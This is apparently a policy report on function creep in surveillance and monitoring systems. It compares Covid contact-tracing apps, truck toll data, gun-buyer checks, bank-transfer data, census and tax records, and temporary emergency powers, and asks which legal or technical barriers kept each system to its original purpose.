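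The public found out only on 4 January 2021, when Tan, a junior minister, answered an MP's question (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day, Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021).

That may well be true, but the delay mattered because many people must have joined TraceTogether while the minister knew that his promise was wrong. In mid-October the government had announced that people would have to use TraceTogether to enter public venues, and by December more than 70% of the population had enrolled.

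In February Singapore's parliament restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data could face two years in prison and a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Some MPs wanted to add other offences, such as those against vulnerable people, but the government refused. The South China Morning Post reported that ministers would have to return to parliament to extend the list.

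The new law therefore took away some of the police's existing powers, but it also made permanent an exception that the minister had told people did not exist. By then, the police had asked for data only once, over a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app (Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

In Western Australia, too, the law allowed more than the government had promised. The government had presented its mandatory check-in app, SafeWA, as being for contact tracing only, but police used ordinary investigation powers to obtain check-in records. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the health department revealed this in March 2021 in response to questions from the state's auditors, who eventually found three cases of police access. The government had publicly confirmed two.

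The Western Australian government asked police to stop accessing Covid check-in app data, but they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. In mid-June the government told the public about the access and introduced a bill to restrict the records to contact tracing. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* (2021) points out that ministers had known since April, and argues that such a law should be in place before an app is launched. Police elsewhere in Australia also obtained check-in records, according to *Exploring the Drivers and Barriers to Uptake for Digital Contact Tracing* (2021).

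In both Western Australia and Singapore, police could get the data without anyone breaking the law or redesigning the system. Each government had made a promise about health data without checking which older laws let the police ask for it. Western Australia then tried to restore its promise in full, while Singapore restored only part of its own.

### Did the disclosure put people off?

Many Singaporeans said they had deleted TraceTogether after the January disclosure, but enrolment kept rising, from 78% on 5 January to above 80% by 1 February. By the end of April it had reached about 92% of the population over the age of six, and only 1,155 of 4.9 million users had asked to be removed, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021).

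These numbers are poor evidence of trust because the government was making TraceTogether a condition of entering public places. People could also delete the app or leave their token at home without formally asking to be removed.

Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) have better evidence on attitudes in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*. They interviewed 4,097 patients and carers at a large public hospital in Singapore between July 2020 and February 2021, and asked about their main concerns with contact-tracing technology. Software scored the answers by adding up the positive and negative words. The average score was lowest in January 2021, when news of police access broke. In January and February, about 16% of the phrases in answers about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. Yet by mid-February, more than 90% of respondents over 50 and 80–90% of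 younger ones were using TraceTogether.

The survey covered different people each month and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the disclosure caused the drop. Counting positive and negative words is also a crude way to measure opinion. Still, the timing and the references to the Code suggest that the news worried people and most of them used TraceTogether anyway. A voluntary app might have lost more users.

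### The Luca app in Germany

In Germany, police accessed data from Luca, a check-in app for restaurants and other venues, although the law already restricted access to health authorities. The app recorded each customer's name, address and phone number and the length of the visit.

In November 2021 a man suffered a fatal fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors looking for witnesses persuaded the local health office to release the details of 21 customers from the contact-tracing app Luca (The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022)). The authorities apparently pretended there had been an infection at the restaurant, according to 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022). Luca encrypted its data, but this didn't protect the customers' details once the health office agreed to help.

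Press reports in January 2022 caused an outcry. The prosecutors admitted having had "no legal basis", apologised to the customers and said they would stop using Luca data (The National, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings to find out how the three offices came to make an unlawful query when the law was so clear (*Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca App*).

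This was rule-breaking rather than function creep, but it shows a weakness of purpose limitation in a system with central records, because the police needed only one health office to cooperate. The Apple and Google system had no list of restaurant customers for the police to obtain.

### Red health codes in Henan

China's health codes controlled people's movements as well as recording them. An app gave each person a colour, which venues and transport stations checked on entry. People infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts got a red code, which barred them from public places.

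In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand it back. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Some told Fortune (Luo, 2022) that their codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station.

A district health office in Zhengzhou said that only people who had failed to report their arrival three days in advance had received red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022). This doesn't fit the official count, in which only 446 of the 1,317 depositors who received red codes were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had no arrival to report.

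The depositors exposed the abuse themselves by complaining online and to journalists. The city's anti-corruption authority investigated and punished four officials and a data company executive. The decision to misuse the health codes had come from Feng Xianbin, a senior official of the city's politics and law commission, a Communist Party body that oversees the police and courts (Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022)).

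Legal experts told Sixth Tone that using health codes for anything except pandemic control was illegal. Zhang (2022) reports in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* that a national health official also said the codes were only for controlling the epidemic.

The following month, Sixth Tone reported that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones, so some depositors faced the same restrictions even after China's authorities had condemned the practice and disciplined the people responsible. The Henan case caused more immediate harm than the police searches in Singapore or Germany, because officials could confine people just by changing the colour of the code on their phones.

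### Phone tracking in Israel

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, had a system known as "the Tool" that could track the location of every mobile phone in the country. The agency normally used it against terrorism, but in March 2020 the government authorised the agency to use it to find people who had been near someone infected. Those people then received text messages ordering them to quarantine.

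The government did this openly, but civil rights groups challenged it in court. On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could use the Tool only when infected people would not cooperate with contact tracers or could not recall where they had been. The ruling restricted the programme but left the law behind it in place (Verfassungsblog, 2021), and the Tool's original security use continued.

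The Tool was also inaccurate. Israel's State Comptroller found that 3.5% to 4.7% of the people it sent into quarantine caught the virus, compared with 24% of those sent by human contact tracers. Toch and Ayalon (2021), in *How mass surveillance can crowd out installations of COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, cite these figures and suggest that the Tool also discouraged people from installing HaMagen, a voluntary app designed to protect privacy. In their survey of 519 Israelis in May 2020, when both were in use, people who thought more highly of the Tool were less likely to install HaMagen, even after the researchers accounted for opinions of the app. Each one-step increase in a person's rating of the Tool was associated with 45% lower odds of installing HaMagen.

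Perhaps these people saw no need for an app when the state was already tracking them. But this was a single survey in a country where everyone was subject to the Tool, so it can't show what they would have done without that tracking. It also measured opinions of a known programme, not the effect of discovering a secret one.

In May 2021, two months after the ruling, the Shin Bet used phone tracking to message hundreds of Palestinians during clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, telling them it would hold them accountable for violence. Some recipients had not been involved. The attorney general later upheld the practice, according to The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters*. The Independent reported that the agency called the misdirected messages an isolated error and changed its guidelines, but told a court that the tracking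 was a legitimate part of its work.

In this episode, the Shin Bet used the same tracking technology it had used for contact tracing, but it had that technology before the pandemic, and there is no sign that it used health records or contact-tracing results. The messages may still have been an abuse of a security power. The earlier decision to use a counterterrorism system on people who might have caught a virus is a clearer example of function creep.

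### Deletion, dormancy and reuse

Singapore wound down TraceTogether in stages. In April 2022 it stopped collecting data from infected people's devices, and in October it ended compulsory check-ins. In February 2023 the health minister said that his ministry had deleted all identifiable contact-tracing data from its databases, except data for one murder case (Ong, 2023, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*). But he described the system as "dormant". The government kept names and contact numbers, left the apps available and collected used tokens so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous variant appeared.

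The government gave up that option a year later. By 1 February 2024 it had deleted the registration details and dismantled the servers, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The 2021 law had required it to delete the tracing data once a minister decided the system was no longer necessary. The law set no deadline for that decision, so the minister could have waited longer. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an independent audit, since outsiders otherwise have to take the government's word that the data is gone.

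Decentralised contact-tracing systems leave less data to delete. Troncoso and colleagues designed a system that removed data from phones and the server after 14 days, so its data would disappear once people stopped using it. Google and Apple also promised to switch off their system region by region when it was no longer needed. Israel could not dismantle the Tool in the same way, because the Shin Bet still wanted it for counterterrorism.

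Singapore's police are keeping the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely, so that it is available if someone challenges the conviction or sentence. Tan told parliament in 2021 that the police request in that case had produced nothing useful, so it isn't clear what the data contains.

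## Which monitoring systems kept to their original purpose?

General laws gave the police a way to get data from Germany's motorway toll for trucks, as they did with Singapore's TraceTogether, but the German parliament wrote an exemption into the toll law. Police chiefs and ministers have asked for the toll data ever since, without success. American background checks on gun buyers have also stayed close to their original purpose. American census and tax records seem to have kept to theirs less well than their reputation suggests. Both have unusually strict confidentiality laws, yet officials used census records against Japanese Americans in the 1940s and tax records against immigrants in 2025.

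### German truck tolls

To charge trucks by distance, the toll system records each truck's number plate, its route, and the place and time of payment. Enforcement records can also include a photograph and the driver's name. Detectives could use this data to work out where a truck had been, so the 2002 toll law restricted the data to toll purposes.

That wording failed its first test, according to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), an analysis by the German Bundestag's research service. In August 2003, more than a year before the toll began, someone stole a container truck fitted with a toll device. A local court in Gummersbach read the restriction narrowly and ordered the seizure of the device's data. The federal data protection commissioner asked parliament to clarify the law, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that ruled out any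 transfer, use or seizure of the data under other laws.

With this addition, the toll law overrode Germany's general data protection act, which let authorities pass on personal data to prosecute crimes, and the code of criminal procedure, which gave investigators further powers.

A harder test of the ban came in 2005, when a driver killed someone with a truck and prosecutors could not use the toll data. The research service thought the ban was constitutional in this case because nothing suggested that the toll data were the only way to solve the crime. It thought the ban might be open to challenge if the data were ever the only way to solve a murder. It also suggested that parliament consider bringing the toll law closer to general data protection law, which has an exception for prosecuting crime.

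Around this time, politicians tried to lift the ban. An interior minister announced that his ministry was drafting a bill to do so, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. The group objected that parliament had agreed to the toll system only on condition that its data be used for no other purpose. Opposition MPs later listed similar demands from a Bavarian interior minister, a former federal prosecutor who wanted to catch traffic offenders, a federal interior minister and the head of the federal criminal police. The government replied that the data served only to collect tolls (Bundesregierung's *Scanning von Kfz-Kennzeichen* (2014)).

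Two state ministers tried again in June 2017 to get police access to the toll data. In *Vorsicht bei der Nutzung von Mautdaten für die Strafverfolgung* (2017), the SPD-Fraktion im Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, the Social Democratic group in North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, opposed them and recalled that every party had promised to use the data only for billing. But the group conceded that access might be proportionate for certain serious crimes if parliament changed the law and a judge approved each request. On 13 July the state's justice minister told its parliament that he had no plans to change the law. About a week later he called for police access in the most serious cases, according to a question in the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen.

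The ban did not stop the police from recording number plates on motorways. From 2008 a gunman fired at hundreds of vehicles, mostly car transporters. The federal police rented their own plate readers for €33,915 a month and ran them at several points on motorways from December 2012 until they arrested a suspect in June 2013. They saved 3,810,438 number plates from 14 days and looked up the owners of 50, according to the Bundesregierung's *Kennzeichenerfassung und Funkzellenabfrage im sogenannten Autotransporter-Fall* (2013). The readers deleted everything else after ten days. This was much narrower than permanent access to the toll system, but it shows that a ban on using one database does not stop authorities from collecting similar data themselves.

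The toll system also expanded in July 2024, from trucks of at least 7.5 tonnes to most trucks above 3.5 tonnes. The bill behind that change was the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2023). Before the bill, officials could use toll data for other purposes only in anonymous form. The bill proposed letting them use pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the truck's identity, to manage traffic or count occupied truck parking spaces. They would have to delete or anonymise these data within 120 days.

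These are real extensions of coverage and purpose, but they concern roads rather than crime. A much larger extension, a toll for cars, failed in 2019 because the EU's Court of Justice found it incompatible with EU law. The operator, Toll Collect, states in *Data protection* that the law strictly prohibits passing the data to third parties. The restriction that people cared about most has remained in place for more than twenty years.

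### American gun-buyer checks

Before selling a gun, a licensed American dealer must check whether the law bars the buyer from having one. The FBI has run the national system for these checks since 1998. Gun owners worried that its records would become a list of who owns guns, and Congress had already banned using the system to create a national registry.

The FBI at first kept records of approved sales for six months to audit its decisions. The National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby, sued and lost in 2000, but its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2001), kept demanding that the records be destroyed immediately. The government shortened the period to 90 days. Congress then used yearly spending laws, starting in 2004, to require the FBI to destroy the records within 24 hours. In the 2012 law it added the word "hereafter", which the Congressional Research Service (2022) takes as a sign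 that Congress meant the rule to be permanent.

The most revealing test came shortly after the September 2001 attacks, when the FBI wanted to check whether people it had detained had bought guns. Some of the relevant records still existed, but The New York Times reported that December that the Justice Department had refused to allow the check because it read the law as permitting the records' use only for audits of the system. The department was willing to use surveillance elsewhere, and in the same months it was defending secret searches for evidence of any federal crime. The political strength of gun owners is therefore the most likely explanation for its refusal.

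Deleting records promptly has drawbacks. In 2002, GAO found that the FBI had used its records to start 235 attempts over six months to recover guns from people who should not have had them. Destroying the records by the next day would have prevented 228 of these attempts. The FBI now audits approvals soon after they happen (Federal Register, 2004). Dealers can also no longer cite a customer's earlier approval to speed up a delayed check, according to an FBI bulletin.

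The rule also covers less than it seems to. The FBI keeps records of refused sales. When it can't finish a check, which happens hundreds of thousands of times a year, it may keep the record for up to 90 days. In *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), the gun-control group Giffords proposes that the FBI keep these records until it reaches a decision, since a dealer may hand over the gun after three business days without an answer. Giffords also argues that patterns in background checks could expose corrupt dealers. Dealers keep a form for each sale, and the federal firearms bureau collects those forms when a dealer closes.

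The list of prohibited buyers has gained new users. In 2014 the Justice Department let tribal agencies consult it when issuing gun permits, and let police consult it before returning or otherwise disposing of guns they held (Federal Register, 2014). Both uses are close to the original purpose of keeping guns from people barred from having them. Over time, the government has shortened how long it keeps records of lawful purchases, the records gun owners feared most.

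### Bank transfers and terrorism

To trace terrorists' money after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks worldwide. The programme was secret until newspapers exposed it in 2006.

By 2010 SWIFT had stopped storing messages between European customers in the United States, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A second, with more safeguards, took effect that August. It lets the Treasury search the data only for information on terrorism and its financing, and only when it already has some reason to link the person it is searching for to terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for a batch of data, and independent overseers can block individual searches.

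The agreement also provides for regular joint reviews by EU and American officials, with representatives of two European data protection authorities (European Commission, 2017). The second review, in 2012, was generally favourable, but the European team wanted closer monitoring of whether the Treasury was deleting data more than five years old (EuropaWire, 2012).

Europol's own data protection supervisors had been harsher in 2011. They found that the Treasury's written requests were too vague for Europol to judge, and that Treasury officials had provided some details orally, which auditors could not check. Europol also has a reason to approve requests, because European police benefit from the searches. The programme produced more than 58,000 leads for European governments from 2019 to 2021, according to Agence Europe. That figure doesn't show how many investigations succeeded, but it helps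 explain why European governments want the programme to continue.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had been getting into SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended in a non-binding vote, but the European Commission declined after the United States denied breaking it. If the NSA did have this access, the limits on the Treasury mattered less than they seemed to, because another agency could avoid them.

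The programme has nevertheless kept its stated purpose. The agreement has its own definition of terrorism, based on violence meant to intimidate people or put pressure on governments. So the American decision to call some drug cartels terrorist organisations should not by itself open European payment data to drug investigators, though it probably does open domestic bank reports to them. However, American analysts make the first judgement about each search, so keeping to this limit depends on the overseers.

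### Sensors and inspectors

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 stations and laboratories to detect explosions. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the network is running.

In December 2004 an earthquake in the Indian Ocean caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people. The network recorded the earthquake, but there was no arrangement for sending its data to tsunami warning centres. Member states approved a trial of data sharing within months and a permanent arrangement in 2006. In 2011 the network helped track radioactive material from the damaged Fukushima power plant. Its underwater microphones also helped searchers find an Argentine submarine lost in 2017.

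This is expansion in the ordinary sense, with new purposes and new users. It is not function creep in Koops's sense, because the states that own the network discussed the change and agreed to it. The treaty also anticipated some peaceful uses of the technology. But the network should not count as a system that kept to its original purpose. Its role grew because its data were useful for something else, which is also why police wanted toll data. Unlike police use of toll data, tsunami warnings harm hardly anyone, and the sensors record the earth rather than people. But stations that can detect the sound of a submarine being lost could interest navies as well as rescuers.

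Nuclear safeguards kept their purpose more strictly, even as they became much more intrusive. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. For two decades, inspectors mostly checked the material countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites close to buildings they had been visiting.

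The IAEA decided that it could make some changes, such as taking environmental samples, under its existing powers, but it needed new consent for others. In 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it report on activities such as uranium mining and making centrifuges, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. This allowed the IAEA to monitor more activities and places and collect more detailed information, but countries could refuse. About 140 have brought a protocol into force. Brazil has not signed one, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

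The Iraqi case also produced a serious abuse. A separate UN commission inspected Iraq's other weapons programmes during the 1990s, and in 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The UN Security Council had imposed those inspections after the Gulf War, rather than negotiating them with Iraq as an equal party. A country that can refuse inspectors has much more influence over what they do, though it can also use that influence to hide a weapons programme.

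### Census answers

American law has protected individual census answers since 1929. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended much of that protection in the Second War Powers Act. The Census Bureau was already giving the army detailed counts of where people of Japanese ancestry lived. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army plan the forced removal of more than 100,000 people, most of them American citizens.

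In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found evidence that the bureau had released names, which it had denied for decades. In August 1943, when such disclosures were legal, the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area for a Secret Service investigation.

The suspension ended in 1947, and Congress later strengthened the protection. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that regulators could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files. Congress changed the law the next year to protect those copies, much as the German parliament changed its law after the Gummersbach decision. In 2001 the PATRIOT Act allowed terrorism investigators to obtain confidential education surveys, but the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the act did not give them access to census records.

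No comparable release of names has come to light since the war. But keeping names secret does little to protect a group that officials want to find. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security and its predecessor counts of people with Arab ancestry by city and postcode. The counts came from published data, so the bureau broke no confidentiality rule.

### Tax returns

President Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against political opponents. In response, Congress made tax information confidential in 1976, with prison terms of up to five years for officials who disclose it unlawfully. It also wrote exceptions into the law and added more over the years, for purposes such as child support, student aid and counterterrorism.

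One of the original exceptions lets an agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax ask the IRS for limited information about a person, if the agency supplies the person's name and address and explains why it needs the information. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to find immigrants who had stayed after a final order to leave, which can be a crime. The acting head of the IRS then resigned. For years the IRS had encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns and had assured them that their information was confidential.

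Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August 2025 the IRS supplied about 47,000. Congress had written an exception for particular investigations, but it had become a way to check a very large list of names against the tax files.

The courts have disagreed about how much of this the law allows. A federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025. In November another judge there, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted further sharing after finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts restricted ICE's use of the data it already had. Later that month an appeals court in Washington upheld the first ruling, accepting that the exception can cover a person's address. Two days later, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, because it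 gave ICE addresses without first checking that ICE had supplied a valid one.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court considered what the agreement permitted on paper, while Kollar-Kotelly considered what the IRS had done. A more careful version of the same programme might therefore be lawful. A court order can stop ICE from using an address, but officers who have already seen it may still remember it.

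### Which barriers held?

The table compares the systems by their main barrier and the hardest test each one faced.

| System | Main barrier | Hardest test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck tolls, since 2002 | Ban with no exception for crime | Killing in 2005 | Police got no access |
| Gun-buyer checks, since 1998 | Deletion and a strong constituency | Terrorism inquiry in 2001 | Justice Department refused the FBI |
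| Bank transfers, under the 2010 agreement | Europe's ability to refuse | Snowden documents in 2013 | Purpose unchanged, but possible access by other means |
| Test-ban sensors, since 1996 | Joint control by states | Tsunami in 2004 | States agreed to new uses |
| Nuclear safeguards, since the 1970s | Consent of each country | Iraq's secret programme | Deeper inspection, same purpose |
| Census answers, since 1929 | Ban | War in 1942 | Congress suspended the ban |
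| Tax returns, since 1976 | Ban with exceptions | Deportation drive in 2025 | Government used an exception on a large scale |

Explicit bans have a mixed record. The toll law and the tax law both forbid other uses, but the toll law has no exception for criminal investigations, so a police force that wants the data has to persuade parliament. Under the tax law, the US government only had to persuade the IRS that an existing exception applied. Even a strict ban has limits, as the census shows, because a legislature that wants the data can repeal it. German ministers often asked for the toll data but never secured the votes to change the law, so the toll ban has not been tested under a government that both wanted to change it and had the majority to do so.

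Deletion is harder to reverse. Congress could repeal the 24-hour deletion rule for gun sales, but the FBI could not recover the records it has already erased. A system that never collects the data is even better protected. When France asked Apple in 2020 to relax its phones' Bluetooth restrictions for a centralised contact-tracing app, Apple did not agree, and the French government had no stored records to seize instead. This is probably the clearest case here of a barrier that held against a determined government, though it also depended on Apple's willingness to refuse. Neither deleting data nor declining to collect it stops a state from starting a new collection, as the German police did with their rented plate readers.

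A party that can refuse to cooperate can also protect against function creep, as long as it wants to. The European Parliament won better terms for bank data by rejecting the first agreement, and the IAEA had to ask states to accept wider inspection powers. Gun owners have had a similar influence without a formal veto, because Congress listens to them. Japanese Americans in 1942 and immigrants without legal status in 2025 had far less political power, and many of them could not vote.

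## How often do narrow monitoring systems expand?

Most of the systems in the earlier sections expanded in at least one way. That doesn't mean that most monitoring systems do, because a system usually gets into the literature when something has gone wrong with it. Koops noted that writers use the term "function creep" to criticise, so they have little reason to write about a database that keeps to its original purpose. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the systems that could have expanded, and no such count seems to exist.

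### How a list of scandals misleads

Suppose a country has 200 monitoring systems and 40 of them expand, so the true rate is 20%. Expansion attracts journalists, lawsuits and academics, so 20 of those 40 reach the literature, compared with only 4 of the other 160. Someone who reads everything available may conclude that 83% of systems expand (20 out of 24), even if all 24 case studies are accurate. This mistake is due to selection bias, which arises when the cases we hear about differ systematically from those we don't.

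Reading more case studies won't fix this. What matters is how much likelier a system is to become known if it expands, which in this example is 20 times (50% divided by 2.5%). The known cases have odds of 5 to 1 in favour of expansion. Dividing by 20 gives 1 to 4, which is the true rate of 20%. With real systems nobody knows what number to divide by, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| How much likelier an expanding system is to become known | True rate if 20 of 24 known systems expanded |
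| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 83% |
| 5 times | 50% |
| 20 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 5% |

Other errors make expansion look rarer than it is. Some expansions stay secret for years. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for almost twelve years before the public found out, and the Census Bureau's release of names in 1943 stayed hidden for more than sixty years. If 10 of the 160 apparently narrow systems in the example had secretly expanded, the true rate of expansion would be 25%.

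Researchers may also stop watching a system before it expands. Sweden's limit on preventive surveillance held from 1973 to 2007, and American tax records had been confidential for almost fifty years when the government used them to look for immigrants to deport. A system with a 2% chance of expanding each year has an 18% chance of expanding within ten years and a 45% chance within thirty, so a rate of expansion means little unless the period is stated.

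Selection bias is probably the larger problem for systems that operate in public, such as road tolls, but secrecy could easily matter more for intelligence programmes.

### The PATRIOT Act's temporary sections

One way to avoid selection bias is to pick a group of systems before looking at what became of them. The PATRIOT Act provides such a group, because Congress set 16 of its sections to expire on 31 December 2005.

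Congress twice postponed the expiration date by a few weeks, then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006 (Yeh and Doyle (2006), *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*). The exceptions were Section 215, on business records, and Section 206, which allows "roving" wiretaps that follow a target between phones. Congress repeatedly extended these two, sometimes for only a few months, until they lapsed in March 2020 (Liu (2021), *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

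So 88% of the group became permanent. This isn't strong evidence of expansion, because a law can become permanent without becoming broader. For example, Section 223 became permanent, and the Congressional Research Service's *USA Patriot Act Sunset* describes it as covering civil liability and discipline for privacy violations. If it had lapsed, people would have had less protection.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, by contrast, never became permanent, but its use still expanded. Congress tightened it in March 2006, and months later the surveillance court let the government use it to collect phone records in bulk.

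The 2006 renewal also restricted some powers and expanded others. Recipients of Section 215 orders gained the right to challenge them, and senior FBI officials had to approve requests for library, medical and tax records. Congress also set a 30-day limit on the first delay in notifying people of a secret search, a power that had never had a sunset clause. But it let some surveillance orders against foreigners run for longer, and added about 20 crimes to the list that can justify a wiretap.

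At least one of the 16 sections (6%) expanded. The real figure may be higher, but finding it would mean tracing how officials used the other 15. Many of the sections, including 215, were themselves expansions of older powers, so they are weak evidence of how often a narrow system starts to grow.

### Six European databases

The European Union has set up six large databases of information about foreigners, for border control, visas, asylum or criminal justice. Vavoula (2020) describes a broad effort to give police as much access as possible to immigration databases, even though managing migration and fighting crime are different aims. The table shows when police gained access to each database.

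| Database | Founding law | Original purpose | Police access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schengen Information System | 1990 | Sharing alerts on wanted or missing people, stolen objects and foreigners refused entry | From the start |
| Eurodac | 2000 | Working out which country must handle an asylum claim | Added by a 2013 law |
| Visa Information System | 2008 | Handling applications for short-stay visas | Agreed in 2008, before the system opened |
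| Entry/Exit System | 2017 | Recording when foreign travellers enter and leave | In the founding law |
| European Travel Information and Authorisation System | 2018 | Screening travellers who don't need a visa | In the founding law |
| European Criminal Records Information System for Third-Country Nationals | 2019 | Finding which countries hold a foreigner's criminal record | From the start, as a criminal justice system |

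Eurodac is a clear case of expansion. It began operating in January 2003 to support asylum policy (European Policy Centre, 2025). A 2013 law let police forces and Europol search asylum seekers' fingerprints, under certain conditions, in cases of terrorism and other serious crime (ECRE, *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact*, 2021). A 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age for collecting biometric data from 14 to 6.

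One database in six (17%) therefore gained police access after it opened. Most of the others couldn't have gained it later because they already had it. Among databases founded without police access, one out of one gained it. Including the Visa Information System could make this two out of two, since the EU decided to build that system in 2004, four years before it agreed on police access.

Six systems are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of monitoring systems, which they aren't, one expansion in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

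A count of expansions within each database would miss how newer databases can start with powers that older ones gained later. Eurodac acquired police access after ten years, whereas lawmakers included it in the Entry/Exit System from the outset, so the newer system hasn't expanded in this respect. Police access is even in the title of its founding regulation, which the EU AI Act cites in full.

It would also miss the connections between them. Statewatch's *Frontex and interoperable databases* traces the current plan to link the databases to 2016, when the European Commission presented terrorist attacks and the arrival of over a million refugees as security threats that called for linking them. Most of that work was due to finish in 2026, but *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026) reports a new plan that runs to 2030.

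### Temporary laws and emergency powers

Researchers have studied much larger groups of temporary laws and emergency powers. These aren't monitoring systems, but they help test the common belief that governments never give up a power.

The most useful evidence comes from Israel. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of the country's parliament had expired. Temporary laws had become common, growing from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth.

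But many of these laws had nothing to do with security. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) mentions one that granted hunting permits to thin out the crow population. Some security measures have lasted much longer than planned. The government declared a state of emergency in 1948, and parliament has extended it every year since. The Shin Bet's power to track phones during the pandemic was meant to last 21 days, but parliament extended it into the following January.

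Even when a state of emergency ends, its measures can continue under ordinary law. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks and kept renewing it for two years. Just before it ended, parliament moved emergency measures into ordinary law, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. A researcher who recorded only whether the emergency had ended would wrongly conclude that the government had given up these powers.

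American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 declared between November 1979 and July 2025, and roughly half were still in force in June 2026. Emergencies usually don't last as long as that share suggests, because many of the 89 are recent. Only six of the 29 declared before 2001 were still being renewed.

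Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, but one became a basis for monitoring AI. President Barack Obama declared it in 2015 in response to foreign hacking. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it in his executive order on AI to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the hacking emergency remains in force.

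*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency worldwide and classified 115 of them, or 13%, as unlawful because governments had declared the emergencies improperly, broken constitutional rules during them or kept them going too long. This figure leaves out anything a government did lawfully, which would exclude most of the expansion in this report. A later study of 850 emergencies, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), found that a "fair share" of countries quickly returned to their earlier level of civil liberties. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power took longer.

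Experimental evidence also supports the ratchet theory of emergency powers, which predicts that existing powers are easier to keep than new ones are to introduce. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. They told some people that the policy was new, and others that it had already been in place for up to five years. People were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, although they had no information about whether it had worked.

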